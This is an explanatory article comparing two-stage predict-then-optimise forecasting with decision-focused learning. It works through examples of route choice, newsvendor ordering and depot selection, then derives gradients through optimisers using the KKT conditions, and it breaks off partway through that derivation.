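# Predict-then-optimise or end-to-end: the case for decision-focused learning

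## What are the two ways to train a forecast that feeds a decision?

Decision-focused learning is a method of training forecasting models whose forecasts feed directly into a decision. It combines machine learning, where programs learn from examples, with operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. For example, a delivery company forecasts travel times and then uses them to compute routes, and a grid operator forecasts electricity demand and then schedules power stations. In both cases, an optimiser (or solver) produces the routes or schedule by finding the best allowed plan for the numbers it receives.

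Most practitioners train the forecaster for accuracy alone, then bring in the optimiser. This is called predict-then-optimise, or the two-stage method. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as simple, modular and still the dominant approach in many applications. Decision-focused learning includes the optimiser in training and grades the forecaster on the resulting decisions. This takes more work, and it is still unclear when the extra work is worthwhile.

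### One driver, two roads

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial for doctoral students and researchers, starts with about the simplest case possible, a choice between two routes, one with a fixed travel time and one whose travel time varies. For example, a driver must choose before setting out between the ring road, which always takes 30 minutes, and the road through town, which takes 20 minutes on a quiet, dry morning and 45 on a busy, wet one.

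The features, x, are whatever the driver can observe beforehand (rain, the hour, the day of the week). The cost vector, c, lists the travel times. On a wet Monday when the town road takes 40 minutes, c = (30, 40), with the ring road first. The forecaster is a function that takes x and returns a predicted cost vector, ĉ. Here only the second entry, for the town road, needs forecasting. In a real street network, c has one entry for every stretch of road, and the forecaster must predict every one.

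The decision is also a vector, with w = (1, 0) for the ring road and w = (0, 1) for the town road. The travel time for a decision is cᵀw, the sum of each entry of c multiplied by the matching entry of w. For the ring road, this is 30 × 1 + 40 × 0 = 30 minutes. The allowed region is the set of permitted decisions, here all pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The optimiser's answer, w*(c), is the allowed decision with the smallest cᵀw.

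This problem is a linear program because the total time is a weighted sum and the rules are also linear. The allowed solutions are the points on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). They include mixtures such as (0.5, 0.5), which would make sense for a fleet that splits between the roads. A single driver can ignore the mixtures, since a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding the shortest route across a whole city is a linear program too. Each stretch of road gets a variable for "on the route or not", and the constraints ensure that a route which enters a junction also leaves it.

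The driver example is simplified in two ways. The first is that the driver knows the constraints exactly and is uncertain only about the costs. Almost all the work that Mandi and colleagues survey assumes this, because a plan based on a wrongly forecast constraint may be impossible to carry out, which is a different kind of failure from a high cost.

The other concerns what the forecaster should predict. Travel times vary from one wet Monday to the next. But the total is linear in c, so the expected time of a route depends only on the average time of each road given the features. A forecaster that got those averages right would give the optimiser everything it needs, and *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) builds its framework on this fact. Some decisions need more than averages. A shop that loses more by running out of stock than by ordering too much also has to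 know how widely demand can vary.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Suppose the forecaster predicts that the town road will take 26 minutes on the wet Monday, but it takes 40. The mistake is usually measured by the squared error, which here is 14² = 196. The mean squared error, the most common prediction loss, is the average of these squared errors over many past days.

The driver experiences the mistake differently. The forecast made the town road look faster, so the driver spent 40 minutes on a trip that the ring road would have covered in 30. Those ten minutes are the regret:

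regret = cᵀw*(ĉ) − cᵀw*(c)

The first term is the cost of the decision that the forecast led to, and the second is the cost of the best decision in hindsight. Both use the true c, so the forecast affects regret only through the decision it produces. Regret can't be negative, and a perfect forecast has zero regret. A forecast of 70 minutes also has zero regret because it sends the driver the right way, even though it is much further from the truth than a forecast of 26.

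The second term doesn't depend on the forecaster. Mandi and colleagues note that minimising average regret is therefore equivalent to minimising the average true cost of the decisions taken. Calculating regret requires a record of the costs of every option, including those not taken. Someone who has only timed the road they took cannot say how much time the other would have saved, and Liu lists incompletely observed costs among the obstacles to the method.

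The definition also needs a rule for ties. If the forecast is (30, 30), the roads tie and the optimiser may return either. Elmachtoub and Grigas count the tied decision that turns out worst. They show that counting the best one instead would give a perfect score to a useless forecaster that predicts zero for every cost, because every decision would then tie.

### The two training loops

Training a forecaster means changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, until the loss is low. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little. Training computes the gradient and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes this as the operation that all standard deep-learning optimisers repeat. Without a gradient, there would be no way to tell which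 direction to move thousands of parameters at once.

Both methods start from the same record of past days, each with its features and its true costs. Mandi and colleagues print the two procedures next to each other, and in words they run like this:

| Step | Two-stage method | Decision-focused learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a past day: x and c | Take a past day: x, c and the best decision in hindsight, w*(c) |
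| 2 | Forecast ĉ from x | Forecast ĉ from x |
| 3 | No optimiser | Run the optimiser on ĉ to get w*(ĉ) |
| 4 | Score the forecast: squared error between ĉ and c | Score the decision: regret of w*(ĉ) under c |
| 5 | Compute the gradient of the squared error | Compute the gradient of the regret, back through the optimiser |
| 6 | Adjust the parameters, take the next day | Adjust the parameters, take the next day |

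The two-stage loop never calls the optimiser, whereas the decision-focused loop calls it for every day in the record on every pass. Training for 50 passes over 1,000 past days therefore takes 50,000 calls.

Step 5 hides most of the difficulty. In the two-stage loop the gradient is routine: the forecast was 14 minutes too low, so raise it. In the decision-focused loop the gradient is a product of three factors, by the chain rule of calculus:

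- how the regret changes with the decision
- how the decision changes with the forecast
- how the forecast changes with the parameters

Standard software handles the first and the last. The middle one is awkward because the driver's choice stays the same as the forecast rises, then switches abruptly at 30 minutes.

After training, the two systems work in the same way. The forecaster takes in features and produces ĉ, and the optimiser returns w*(ĉ). Elmachtoub and Grigas stress that their approach keeps this sequence of predicting and then optimising. The systems differ only in the forecaster's parameters, and therefore in the kind of mistake it tends to make.

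That last point is the main argument for the method. If forecasts could be perfect, the choice of training method would hardly matter, since optimising with the true costs always leads to the best decision. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, observe that in complex tasks every model makes some errors, and that training implicitly determines where they fall. Two-stage training does this without taking the decision into account.

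A third approach skips the forecast and trains a model to choose a decision directly from the features. For example, given rain and Monday as inputs, the model outputs "ring road". Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, place decision-focused training between this approach and the two-stage method, because it still makes a forecast but tunes it to the task.

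### Where the idea came from

The idea predates the names now used for it. In *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, a reprint of a 1997 journal paper, Bengio (1998) connected a small neural network that rated stocks to a trading module that decided what to buy and sell. In one version, the network learned to predict three-month returns by minimising mean squared error, and a hand-tuned trading rule acted on its output. In the other, training adjusted the network and a smoother trading rule together to maximise profit after transaction costs.

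The data were monthly figures for 35 Canadian stocks, with a test period from March 1989 to February 1995. Over ten runs, the version trained on prediction error returned an average of 9.7% a year, and the version trained on profit returned 14.2%. Buying all the stocks in equal amounts and holding them returned 6.8%. Only the version trained on profit had a trading rule with learned settings, so some of its advantage over the other version may come from the rule rather than the forecasts.

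Bengio also gave a general reason to expect a gap. When training has minimised the squared error, the slope of the error is zero for every parameter. The slope of the profit for those parameters will generally not be zero, so some further small change would raise the profit. This argument is correct, but it applies only to the training data. A model can fit that data more closely and still do worse on new days, so the test-period returns matter more than this argument.

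According to Donti and colleagues, virtually all the follow-up work over the next two decades stayed with the financial application. Meanwhile, operations researchers approached the same gap from the other side, using terms from business computing. Predictive analytics forecasts what will happen, and prescriptive analytics recommends what to do about it. *The Analytics Journey* (2010), an INFORMS magazine article giving IBM's view of the field, used both terms alongside a third, "descriptive", for analysis of what has already happened. In the driver's case, the forecaster is the predictive part and the optimiser is the prescriptive part.

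Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, complained that machine learning had become good at forecasting demand from data such as web searches, but that it remained unclear how to turn a good prediction into a good decision. One of their methods finds the past cases whose features most resemble today's and picks the decision with the lowest average cost across them. This takes account of the whole spread of outcomes, which helps the shop with its stock. It makes no difference to the driver, for whom it amounts to averaging the times on similar days and taking the faster road. Elmachtoub and Grigas make the same point more generally, and add that Bertsimas and Kallus train their models without using the structure of the decision problem. The work of Bertsimas and Kallus, though influential, is therefore a refinement of the two-stage method. Sadana, Chenreddy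 and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, say it appears to be the first formal statement of that method.

Two papers revived training on the decision itself in 2017. Donti and colleagues worked out how to pass gradients through an optimiser when the costs are smooth curves and the forecast is a probability distribution, and tested the method on inventory, power scheduling and battery storage. For problems with a linear objective, like the driver's, Elmachtoub and Grigas defined regret as a training loss and proposed a more tractable substitute for it. Wilder and colleagues then extended the approach to combinatorial problems, where the decision is a choice from a finite set, such as which applicants to match with which homes. Their framework, which they called decision-focused learning, appeared as a preprint in 2018 and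 at a conference in 2019. The name is now used for a much wider range of problems than they had in mind.

### Several names for the same thing

The field has no settled vocabulary, and each method has several names. "Decision-focused learning", "smart predict-then-optimise", "task-based learning", "integrated estimation and optimisation" and "integrated learning and optimisation", the label that Sadana and colleagues prefer, all mean training the forecaster on the quality of its decisions. Liu adds "decision-aware learning" and "predict+optimize". Sadana and colleagues call the two-stage method "sequential learning and optimisation", and Mandi and colleagues call it "prediction-focused learning". Regret is also called "SPO loss" or "decision loss". "Task loss" is slightly broader and covers any score that depends on the decision.

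Two terms are confusing because writers use them differently. Most use "predict-then-optimise" for the two-stage method, but Mandi and colleagues use it for the problem that both methods try to solve, so in their survey decision-focused learning is a way of doing predict-then-optimise. "End-to-end learning" is often another name for decision-focused learning, but it can also mean any method that trains on the final decision, including models that never produce a forecast.

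## Why can a more accurate forecast lead to a worse decision?

A perfect forecast has zero regret, and a more accurate forecast often has less regret than a less accurate one. But it can have more regret for three reasons, each with its own remedy. A model may be too simple to fit the costs everywhere, and may fit them well where the decision is obvious but badly where the options are close. A model may forecast the average when the best decision depends on another number, such as a level that demand rarely exceeds. Or a model may forecast two quantities separately when the decision depends on how they vary together.

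### A line that fits well and chooses badly

In a version of the two-road example with simpler numbers, road A always costs 1.5. The cost of road B depends on one feature, x, such as how hard it is raining on a scale from 0 to 3. Road B costs 0, 1, 4 and 9 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the driver should take B when x is 0 or 1 and A when x is 2 or 3. The forecaster has one record for each value of x, and its model can only fit a straight line.

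Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, picks the line with the smallest mean squared error. Here that line is ŷ = 3x − 1, where ŷ is the forecast cost of road B. The table compares it with a much cruder line, ŷ = x.

| x | True cost of B | Best road | Forecast 3x − 1 | Road taken | Forecast x | Road taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B | −1 | B | 0 | B |
| 1 | 1 | B | 2 | **A** | 1 | B |
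| 2 | 4 | A | 5 | A | 2 | A |
| 3 | 9 | A | 8 | A | 3 | A |

The least-squares line misses every point by exactly 1, so its mean squared error is 1. At x = 1 it forecasts a cost of 2 for road B, above road A's 1.5, so the driver takes road A. Road B would have cost only 1, so the regret is 0.5. The line ŷ = x has a mean squared error of (0 + 0 + 4 + 36)/4 = 10, mostly because it forecasts 3 instead of 9 at x = 3, but it gives the right choice of road at all four points.

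The least-squares line improves on ŷ = x mainly where the improvement doesn't affect the decision. It cuts the error at x = 3 from 6 to 1 and the error at x = 2 from 2 to 1, but road A is chosen at both points under either forecast. It also adds an error of 1 at x = 0, which is harmless, and an error of 1 at x = 1, which leads to a worse decision. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the high value at x = 3 strongly influences the line even though the choice there is easy.

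The choice between these two lines exaggerates the conflict. The line ŷ = 3.2x − 1.8 also picks the right road every time, and its mean squared error is only 1.3. But training on regret alone would not favour this line over ŷ = x, since both have zero regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas meet the same problem in an example with 20 data points and two roads whose costs both vary. Any pair of lines that cross at an x between 0.8 and 0.9 has zero regret on their data, and the pair they draw looks nothing like the data. They suggest mixing some squared error into the loss to avoid such results.

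Liu gives a similar example with noisy data, in which the least-squares line leads to switching roads at x = 4 when the right place to switch is around x = 1. Liu adds that collecting more records from beyond x = 4 would improve the fit, but the decision there is already clear. Records from near x = 1 are much more useful, because a better estimate there could change the choice.

Anyone who sees a simple model make poor decisions should try a richer one before changing the loss. In this example, if the forecaster may add an x² term, least squares finds ŷ = x², with zero error and zero regret, and decision-focused learning has nothing left to improve. The family of straight lines is called misspecified because it does not contain the true relationship, and the family of quadratic curves is called well-specified because it does. The example makes a richer model look like an easier fix than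 it usually is, because there are only four points and they have no noise. A more flexible model usually needs more data, and how least squares and decision-focused learning compare on limited data is a separate statistical question.

### Only crossing a border changes the decision

In the example, the forecast matters only through whether it falls above or below 1.5. Larger linear programs have many such borders, and these have a regular shape. Take one corner of the allowed region, wⱼ, and collect all the cost vectors for which it is optimal:

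Nⱼ = {c : cᵀwⱼ ≤ cᵀw for every allowed w}

This set is a cone, meaning that if it contains c, it also contains every positive multiple of c. Doubling all the costs, for example, doubles the total for every plan and so leaves their ranking unchanged. Each corner has its own cone, and together the cones cover all possible costs, since some corner is always optimal. The decision stays the same as long as the forecast stays inside one cone.

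For the driver choosing between the ring road and the town road, the possible travel times form a plane, with the ring road's time on one axis and the town road's on the other. The diagonal where the two times are equal divides the plane into two cones. The true times on the wet Monday, (30, 40), and the forecast (30, 26) lie on opposite sides of the diagonal. The forecast of 70 minutes did no harm because (30, 70) is on the same side as the true times.

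Mandi and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two items whose true values are 2.5 and 3, where higher is better. The forecasts (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) both have a squared error of 1. The first forecast leads to the right choice because it still ranks the second item higher. The second forecast leads to the wrong choice, with a regret (the value lost) of 0.5. The forecast (0.5, 3) has a squared error of 4 but no regret, because underrating the less valuable item does not change which item ranks higher.

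How close a forecast is to the nearest border therefore says more about its risk than its overall uncertainty does. When wⱼ is the best plan under the forecast, Liu gives this distance as the smallest value, over all the other corners wₖ, of

ĉᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ) / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖

The numerator is how much more expensive the rival plan is under the forecast, and the denominator is how different the two plans are. For the forecast (30, 26), the distance to the border is 4/√2, or about 2.8. The choice would be correct if the true costs lay within 2.8 of that forecast, but they were 14 away. Liu uses the same comparison to decide when to stop collecting data about a given situation. Once the distance to the border exceeds the remaining uncertainty in the forecast, more data may improve the forecast but can't change the decision.

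The same reasoning applies to problems where the answers must be whole numbers, such as choosing which parcels to load. These also have a finite list of candidate plans, and each is best within its own region of costs.

### How regret differs from forecast error

Liu lists several properties of regret that follow from this geometry.

Multiplying every entry of the forecast by the same positive number leaves regret unchanged, because the forecast stays in the same cone. The driver makes the same choice whether the forecast is (30, 26) or (15, 13). Halving only the town road's time would change the comparison. Doubling the true costs, however, doubles the regret.

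Regret is also asymmetric. If the forecast for the town road is 26 minutes and the true time is 40, the driver takes it and loses ten minutes compared with the 30-minute ring road. If the forecast is 40 and the true time is 26, the driver takes the ring road and loses four minutes. The squared error is 196 in both cases. The direction of the error matters too. When the true time is 40, a forecast of 54 is as far off as a forecast of 26, but the driver takes the ring road and loses no time.

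Regret is constant within a cone. On the wet Monday, every forecast for the town road below 30 minutes leads to a regret of ten, and every forecast above 30 leads to zero. Improving the forecast from 10 to 29 minutes therefore leaves regret at ten, but a further improvement to 31 minutes reduces it to zero.

Forecast error does, however, set a ceiling on regret:

regret ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ × diameter of the allowed region

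The diameter is the greatest distance between any two allowed decisions. The proof is short. Regret is cᵀ(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)), and adding and subtracting ĉ splits it into two parts:

(c − ĉ)ᵀ(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)) + ĉᵀ(w*(ĉ) − w*(c))

The second part is never positive, because w*(ĉ) is the plan with the lowest total under ĉ. Regret is therefore at most the first part, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the driver, this bound is 14 × √2, or about 19.8 minutes, while the actual regret is ten minutes.

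This inequality is the best general argument for the two-stage method, because it means that a small enough forecast error guarantees good decisions, even if the forecaster ignores the optimiser. But the ceiling can be very loose. In a street network, two non-overlapping routes of 50 stretches each are a distance of 10 apart, so the ceiling is at least ten times the forecast error. That error also includes mistakes on every stretch in the city, even those no sensible route would use.

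Liu also proves that regret never falls as the forecast moves away from the true costs in a fixed direction, so shrinking every error in the same proportion can't make decisions worse. A more accurate forecast can do harm only if its errors shrink unevenly, or if some of them grow or change direction. On the wet Monday, when the true times were (30, 40), a driver using a forecast of (45, 55) would go the right way. A forecast of (44, 42) is closer to the truth on both roads, but a driver using it would go through town.

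### When the average is the wrong number

So far, the features have determined the costs exactly. Usually the costs vary even when the features are the same, and even the best forecaster can only learn their distribution. For a linear objective with known constraints, like the driver's, the average of each cost given the features (its conditional mean) is still enough to choose the best decision on average.

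Forecasting the correct average does not bring regret down to zero. Suppose the town road takes 20 or 45 minutes with equal probability, and the driver cannot tell beforehand which it will be. The average is 32.5, so the driver takes the ring road, which takes 30. Half the time the town road would have saved ten minutes, so the average regret is five. A forecast of 26 would send the driver through town and raise the average regret to 7.5. The extra 2.5 minutes equals that forecast's regret measured against the average costs (32.5 − 30). Liu shows that this equality holds in general, so no forecast can beat the correct average. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove the same result, provided that the average costs have a single best decision, because a tie could be broken badly.

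Squared error suits this case because the forecast that minimises it is the average. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that absolute error leads instead to the median, and that an error measure that penalises forecasts that are too high and too low at different rates leads to a quantile. The 0.9 quantile of demand, for instance, is the level that demand stays at or below with probability 0.9.

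The newsvendor problem, a standard problem in operations research, shows why the target matters. A shop must order stock before it knows the demand. In this example, demand is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 units. Each unit of shortage costs 9 in lost sales, and each unit of surplus costs 1.

| Order | Cost if demand is 50 | Cost if demand is 100 | Cost if demand is 150 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
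| 50 | 0 | 450 | 900 | 450 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 450 | 166.7 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Average demand is 100. A forecast of 100 gets the average exactly right, but a shop that orders 100 pays more than three times as much as one that orders 150.

Ordering one more unit saves 9 if demand exceeds the current order and costs 1 otherwise. Adding units is therefore worthwhile as long as the probability that the current order covers demand is below 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. An order of 100 covers demand with probability two thirds, so the shop should order more, up to 150. In general, the best order is the quantile of demand given by the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs. If the two costs were equal, the best order would be the median, which here is also 100.

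In the newsvendor problem, unlike the straight-line and rain examples, a richer model of average demand would not help, because the predicted average already has no error.

Some common error measures would make the decision worse. Percentage error heavily penalises a forecast that is too high when demand is low, and the forecast that minimises it in this example is 50. Ordering 50 costs 450 on average, nine times as much as the best order. Percentage error is popular in business. In the three most recent surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

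Gneiting also simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset over 100,000 days to show how badly the wrong measure can mislead. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always forecast the true average for the day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, but the pessimist won narrowly on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and by a wide margin on percentage error. The optimist won when Gneiting divided the error by the forecast instead of the outcome. He concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast must either name the quantity they want, such as the average or a particular quantile, or say in advance how they will score the forecast.

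The shop can easily follow this advice by replacing squared error with its own costs, which are 9 for each unit the forecast is too low and 1 for each unit it is too high. Bertsimas and Kallus point out that this is the loss used in quantile regression, a standard statistical method. So in the newsvendor problem, training on the cost of the decision is the same as forecasting the right quantile. This example is a good argument against training on squared error by habit, but a weak argument for decision-focused learning in particular.

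Other problems also need more than averages. Liu mentions investors who want to limit risk as well as earn a high return, since risk depends on how widely returns vary. The need is less obvious when a decision has a later step. Suppose the driver can spend three extra minutes to reach a junction where both roads begin and a sign shows the current time through town. The driver should take this detour, because the sign will show 20 minutes half the time and the ring road is available otherwise, giving a true average of 3 + (20 + 30)/2 = 28 minutes. A driver who used only the 32.5-minute average for the town route would reject the detour, expecting to end up on the ring road anyway and take 33 minutes instead of 30. Averages can also mislead when constraints depend on unknown quantities, and the plan may then turn out to be impossible.

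### Forecasting the whole distribution

For a single product, the two costs determine the right quantile. When several products compete for space, it may be impossible to know the right quantile in advance. Bertsimas and Kallus worked with a distributor of films and music that supplies about 50,000 shops, has over half a million titles and is limited mainly by shelf space. If each title had its own shelf and its own unit costs, the problem would split into separate newsvendor problems. On a shared shelf, the best order for each title is still a quantile of its demand, but that quantile depends on how strongly all the other titles compete for the space. This can't be worked out without the forecasts for every title.

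A forecast of the whole distribution avoids the difficulty, and Bertsimas and Kallus build one from past cases. They give each past case i a weight according to how closely its features resemble today's, and then choose the decision w that minimises

Σᵢ weightᵢ(x) × cost(w, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is what happened in case i. If the three most similar days had demands of 50, 100 and 150, this would reproduce the newsvendor table and lead to an order of 150, without anyone having to calculate a quantile.

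The weights can come from ordinary prediction methods. With nearest neighbours, the k most similar cases each get a weight of 1/k and the rest get zero. With kernel methods, the weight usually falls gradually with distance. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases into groups. A past case gets weight from every tree that puts it in the same group as today's case, and more weight if the group is small. *Prescribe-then-Select* (2025) describes this approach as a weighted form of sample average approximation, the older technique of choosing the decision that would have had the lowest average cost over all past cases.

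This is still a two-stage method. Bertsimas and Kallus prove that, under mild conditions, the cost of its decisions approaches the best achievable cost as data accumulate when it uses nearest neighbours or kernels. They have no such proof for trees and forests, although the decisions from both also approached that cost in their experiments.

One of those experiments compares the approach with a point forecast, a single number for each unknown. In a simulated shipping problem, a company stocks five warehouses before it knows the demand at twelve locations. When a random forest forecast average demand, the cost of the resulting decisions soon stopped falling, however much data the forest had, because the optimiser treated the forecast as certain. The cost of a method that ignored the features also levelled off above the best possible cost. The weighted methods kept improving towards that best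 cost.

The point forecast beat most of the weighted methods when Bertsimas and Kallus reduced the noise until the features almost determined demand. This makes sense, since there was little spread left to account for. In the original version, the features explained only about 16% of the variation in demand. With fewer than about 64 records, ignoring the features worked at least as well as anything else. So the harm from using an average depends on how much uncertainty remains once the features are taken into account, and a shop with very predictable demand may hardly notice it.

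For the media distributor, Bertsimas and Kallus report that their method, using random-forest weights, achieved 88% of the possible improvement. Zero represents decisions that ignore the features, and 100% represents decisions made with perfect foresight. The figure is impressive as a measure of the value of the data, which included web searches and film reviews. It doesn't compare the method with decision-focused learning, so we can't tell from it which would have served the distributor better.

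Forecasting a full distribution can produce too many outcomes for an optimiser to check. Twenty products with three possible levels of demand each have about 3.5 billion combinations. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) uses this problem as an argument for training on decisions. It shows that for a large class of convex problems (roughly, those where any local optimum is also the overall optimum), one number per unknown is enough if the model is trained to choose the number that leads to the best decision. In the newsvendor problem that number would be 150, which makes the optimiser order the right amount even though it is no longer a forecast of average demand. A point forecast also needs far fewer parameters than a distribution.

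Decision-focused learning has limits too. Suppose an organiser has to book a field, a hall or a tent. The field costs nothing extra on a dry day and 100 on a wet one, the hall costs 100 on a dry day and nothing extra on a wet one, and the tent costs 30 either way. If the chance of rain is 50%, the tent is the best choice, because the field and the hall each cost 50 on average. But an optimiser that receives a forecast of either "rain" or "dry" will never book the tent, because the hall is cheaper if it rains and the field is cheaper if it doesn't. No training method can fix this if the forecast has to be one of those two words. Liu cites similar counterexamples for shops with several products, where no single forecast of demand leads to the best order. *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues, 2025) studies which properties of a problem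 make a single value enough and which call for a distribution.

### When unknowns move together

A distribution forecast has to cover how the unknowns vary together as well as how each one varies alone. Separate averages lose that information. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) focuses on this loss. Earlier work mostly explained the advantage of decision-focused learning by imperfect models, which have to make errors somewhere. Cameron and colleagues show that the two-stage method can fail even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn every average exactly.

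Whether correlation matters depends on how the unknowns enter the objective. If costs simply add up, it makes no difference. The average time for a route is the sum of the average times for its stretches, even if rain slows all of them at once. Trouble can start when the objective multiplies unknowns, for example travel time by the number of parcels. For two quantities T and D,

average of T × D = (average of T) × (average of D) + covariance of T and D

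The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. A forecast of only their averages omits the covariance.

Suppose a delivery company is choosing which of two depots should serve a district, and wants to minimise travel time multiplied by parcels. It rains on half the days. A trip from the central depot takes 10 minutes on dry days and 30 on wet ones, while a trip from the motorway depot always takes 22. Customers order 10 parcels on dry days and 30 on wet days. The company correctly forecasts an average trip of 20 minutes from the central depot and average demand of 20 parcels. Multiplying the averages gives 400 parcel-minutes for the central depot and 440 for the motorway depot, so the company picks the central depot. But the central depot's true average is (10 × 10 + 30 × 30)/2 = 500 parcel-minutes, so the motorway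 depot would have been better, even though both forecasts were accurate as averages.

If customers instead order 30 parcels on dry days and 10 on wet ones, the true cost of the central depot falls to 300. Using the separate averages still gives 400, which is just as wrong as before, but the central depot is now the right choice, so the error does not make the decision worse.

Cameron and colleagues study objectives in which each coefficient combines two unknowns. They prove that the two-stage method, which predicts the average of each unknown separately, is optimal if the combination is linear, or if it is a product and the two unknowns are independent given the features. For any nonlinear combination, they show how to construct a case where the method is not optimal. For products, the gap between its decision and the best one can grow without limit as the problem gets larger. The proof pairs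 up quantities so that one of the two is always zero. If a pair is (2, 0) on half the days and (0, 2) on the others, the product is always zero, but both averages are 1, and so is their product. If that product is a penalty in the objective, the optimiser selects a worse option to avoid a penalty that never occurs, and the total loss grows with the number of pairs.

Cameron and colleagues also draw on an older measure from operations research, the price of correlation. This is the worst-case ratio between the cost of a plan that treats all unknowns as independent and the cost of the best plan. In one network-flow problem where planners can act again after the uncertainty resolves, the ratio between the costs of the plans produced by the two training methods can be at least of the order of 2ᵈ, where d is the number of unknowns. Results like these describe carefully built worst cases and don't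 show how often a real company would meet one. Cameron and colleagues also prove that decision-focused learning can itself miss the best decision in some problems.

They also simulated a more ordinary case, in which a company chooses one of 20 possible locations for a site to serve 20 customers. A hidden factor such as the weather affected demand, and it also affected travel times for half of the locations. They varied the correlation between demand and those travel times from perfectly negative to perfectly positive in 11 steps and repeated each step ten times. With no correlation, the two methods did equally well. As the correlation became more positive, the two-stage method underestimated the cost of the affected sites, chose them too often and fell further behind. Negative correlation also distorted the estimates but changed the gap much less, because the two-stage method still tended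 to pick the right site.

The decision-focused model matched the best available benchmark at every step. That benchmark was very simple and used no decision-focused training. It averaged the product of travel time and demand in past data and gave the result to the optimiser. The decision-focused model also forecast this product directly, while the two-stage method had to forecast travel time and demand separately. Much of the gap between the two methods in this experiment therefore comes from what they forecast, and a company could close that part of it by forecasting the product.

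Another remedy is to add the cause of the correlation to the forecaster's features. In the depot example, a forecaster that takes rain as an input can predict the right travel time and demand for wet and dry days. The company can then use the central depot when it is dry and the motorway depot when it is wet, which brings the average cost down to 380. Cameron and colleagues accept this remedy in principle but warn that possible sources of correlation are numerous and hard to find. A company may not think to include the weather, a school holiday or a football match.

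Cameron and colleagues found several published systems that multiply forecasts in this way, for bus routes, shared taxis, car factories' supply chains and the placing of depots. In the bus and taxi papers, they found no sign that anyone had allowed for the weather. That omission is probably not always harmful. Rain tends to slow buses down and reduce the number of passengers, a negative correlation of the kind that made little difference in their simulation. For taxis, rain raises demand in the rush hour and lowers it at other times. They could not obtain the raw data behind any of these systems, so they could not measure whether the correlations had changed any decisions.

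## How can a model learn from decisions when the best decision changes in jumps?

If the costs are smooth curves, researchers can calculate how the best decision shifts with the forecast. If the costs are linear, training by gradients fails because regret is flat within each cone. To get around this, they can add a small curved term to the objective, or run the solver on altered forecasts and compare its answers. Both methods produce a usable gradient, but for a slightly different problem from the real one.

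### Where the chain breaks

With θ for the forecaster's parameters, the chain rule from the training loop reads:

d regret/dθ = (d regret/dw\*) × (dw\*/dĉ) × (dĉ/dθ)

Suppose the driver's forecaster has a single parameter, θ, and predicts that the town road will take 20 minutes plus θ minutes for every millimetre of rain. On the wet Monday, 3 mm of rain falls. With θ = 2 the forecast is 26 minutes, so the driver goes through town, and the trip takes 40 minutes instead of 30.

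The last factor is 3, because raising θ by one adds three minutes to the forecast. The first factor is the true cost vector, (30, 40), because regret is cᵀw\* minus a constant. But the middle factor is zero, because the driver still takes the town road if the forecast rises from 26 to 26.01 minutes. The product is therefore zero, so training leaves θ at 2 even though any value above 3⅓ would save the driver ten minutes. At exactly 3⅓ the roads tie and the derivative does not exist.

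Pogančić, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, stress that the main problem is a derivative that equals zero almost everywhere, and that the missing derivatives at the ties are a minor nuisance. Mandi and colleagues point out that every linear program has this problem, since its solutions are corners. Integer programs, where the decisions must be whole numbers, have it too and are usually much harder to solve.

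### Differentiating the conditions for an optimum

In some problems, the best decision changes gradually as the forecast changes. Suppose two power stations must together supply 10 units of electricity, and running station i at level wᵢ costs ĉᵢwᵢ + ½wᵢ², where ĉᵢ is the forecast fuel price. The squared term makes each extra unit cost more than the last. With ĉ = (4, 6), the cheapest plan is w = (6, 4). If ĉ₁ rises by 0.1, the cheapest plan moves to (5.95, 4.05).

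This is a small quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The general form is to minimise ½wᵀQw + ĉᵀw subject to Aw = b and Gw ≤ h. Larger ones rarely have a formula for the answer, but every optimal answer satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

- Qw + ĉ + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0
- Aw = b
- λᵢ(Gw − h)ᵢ = 0 for every limit i, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and Gw ≤ h

The numbers in ν and λ are multipliers on the constraints. For example, λᵢ is the rate at which the total cost would fall if limit i became looser. The third condition means that a limit either binds or has a multiplier of zero.

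Now let the forecast change by a tiny amount dĉ. The conditions must still hold afterwards, so the changes in the decision and the prices have to satisfy

- Q dw + Aᵀdν + Gᵀdλ = −dĉ
- A dw = 0
- λᵢ(G dw)ᵢ + (Gw − h)ᵢ dλᵢ = 0

These equations are linear, and solving them gives the missing factor, dw/dĉ. In the last line, a limit with room to spare drops out because its multiplier is zero and stays zero. If a limit binds with a positive multiplier, the decision can only move along it.

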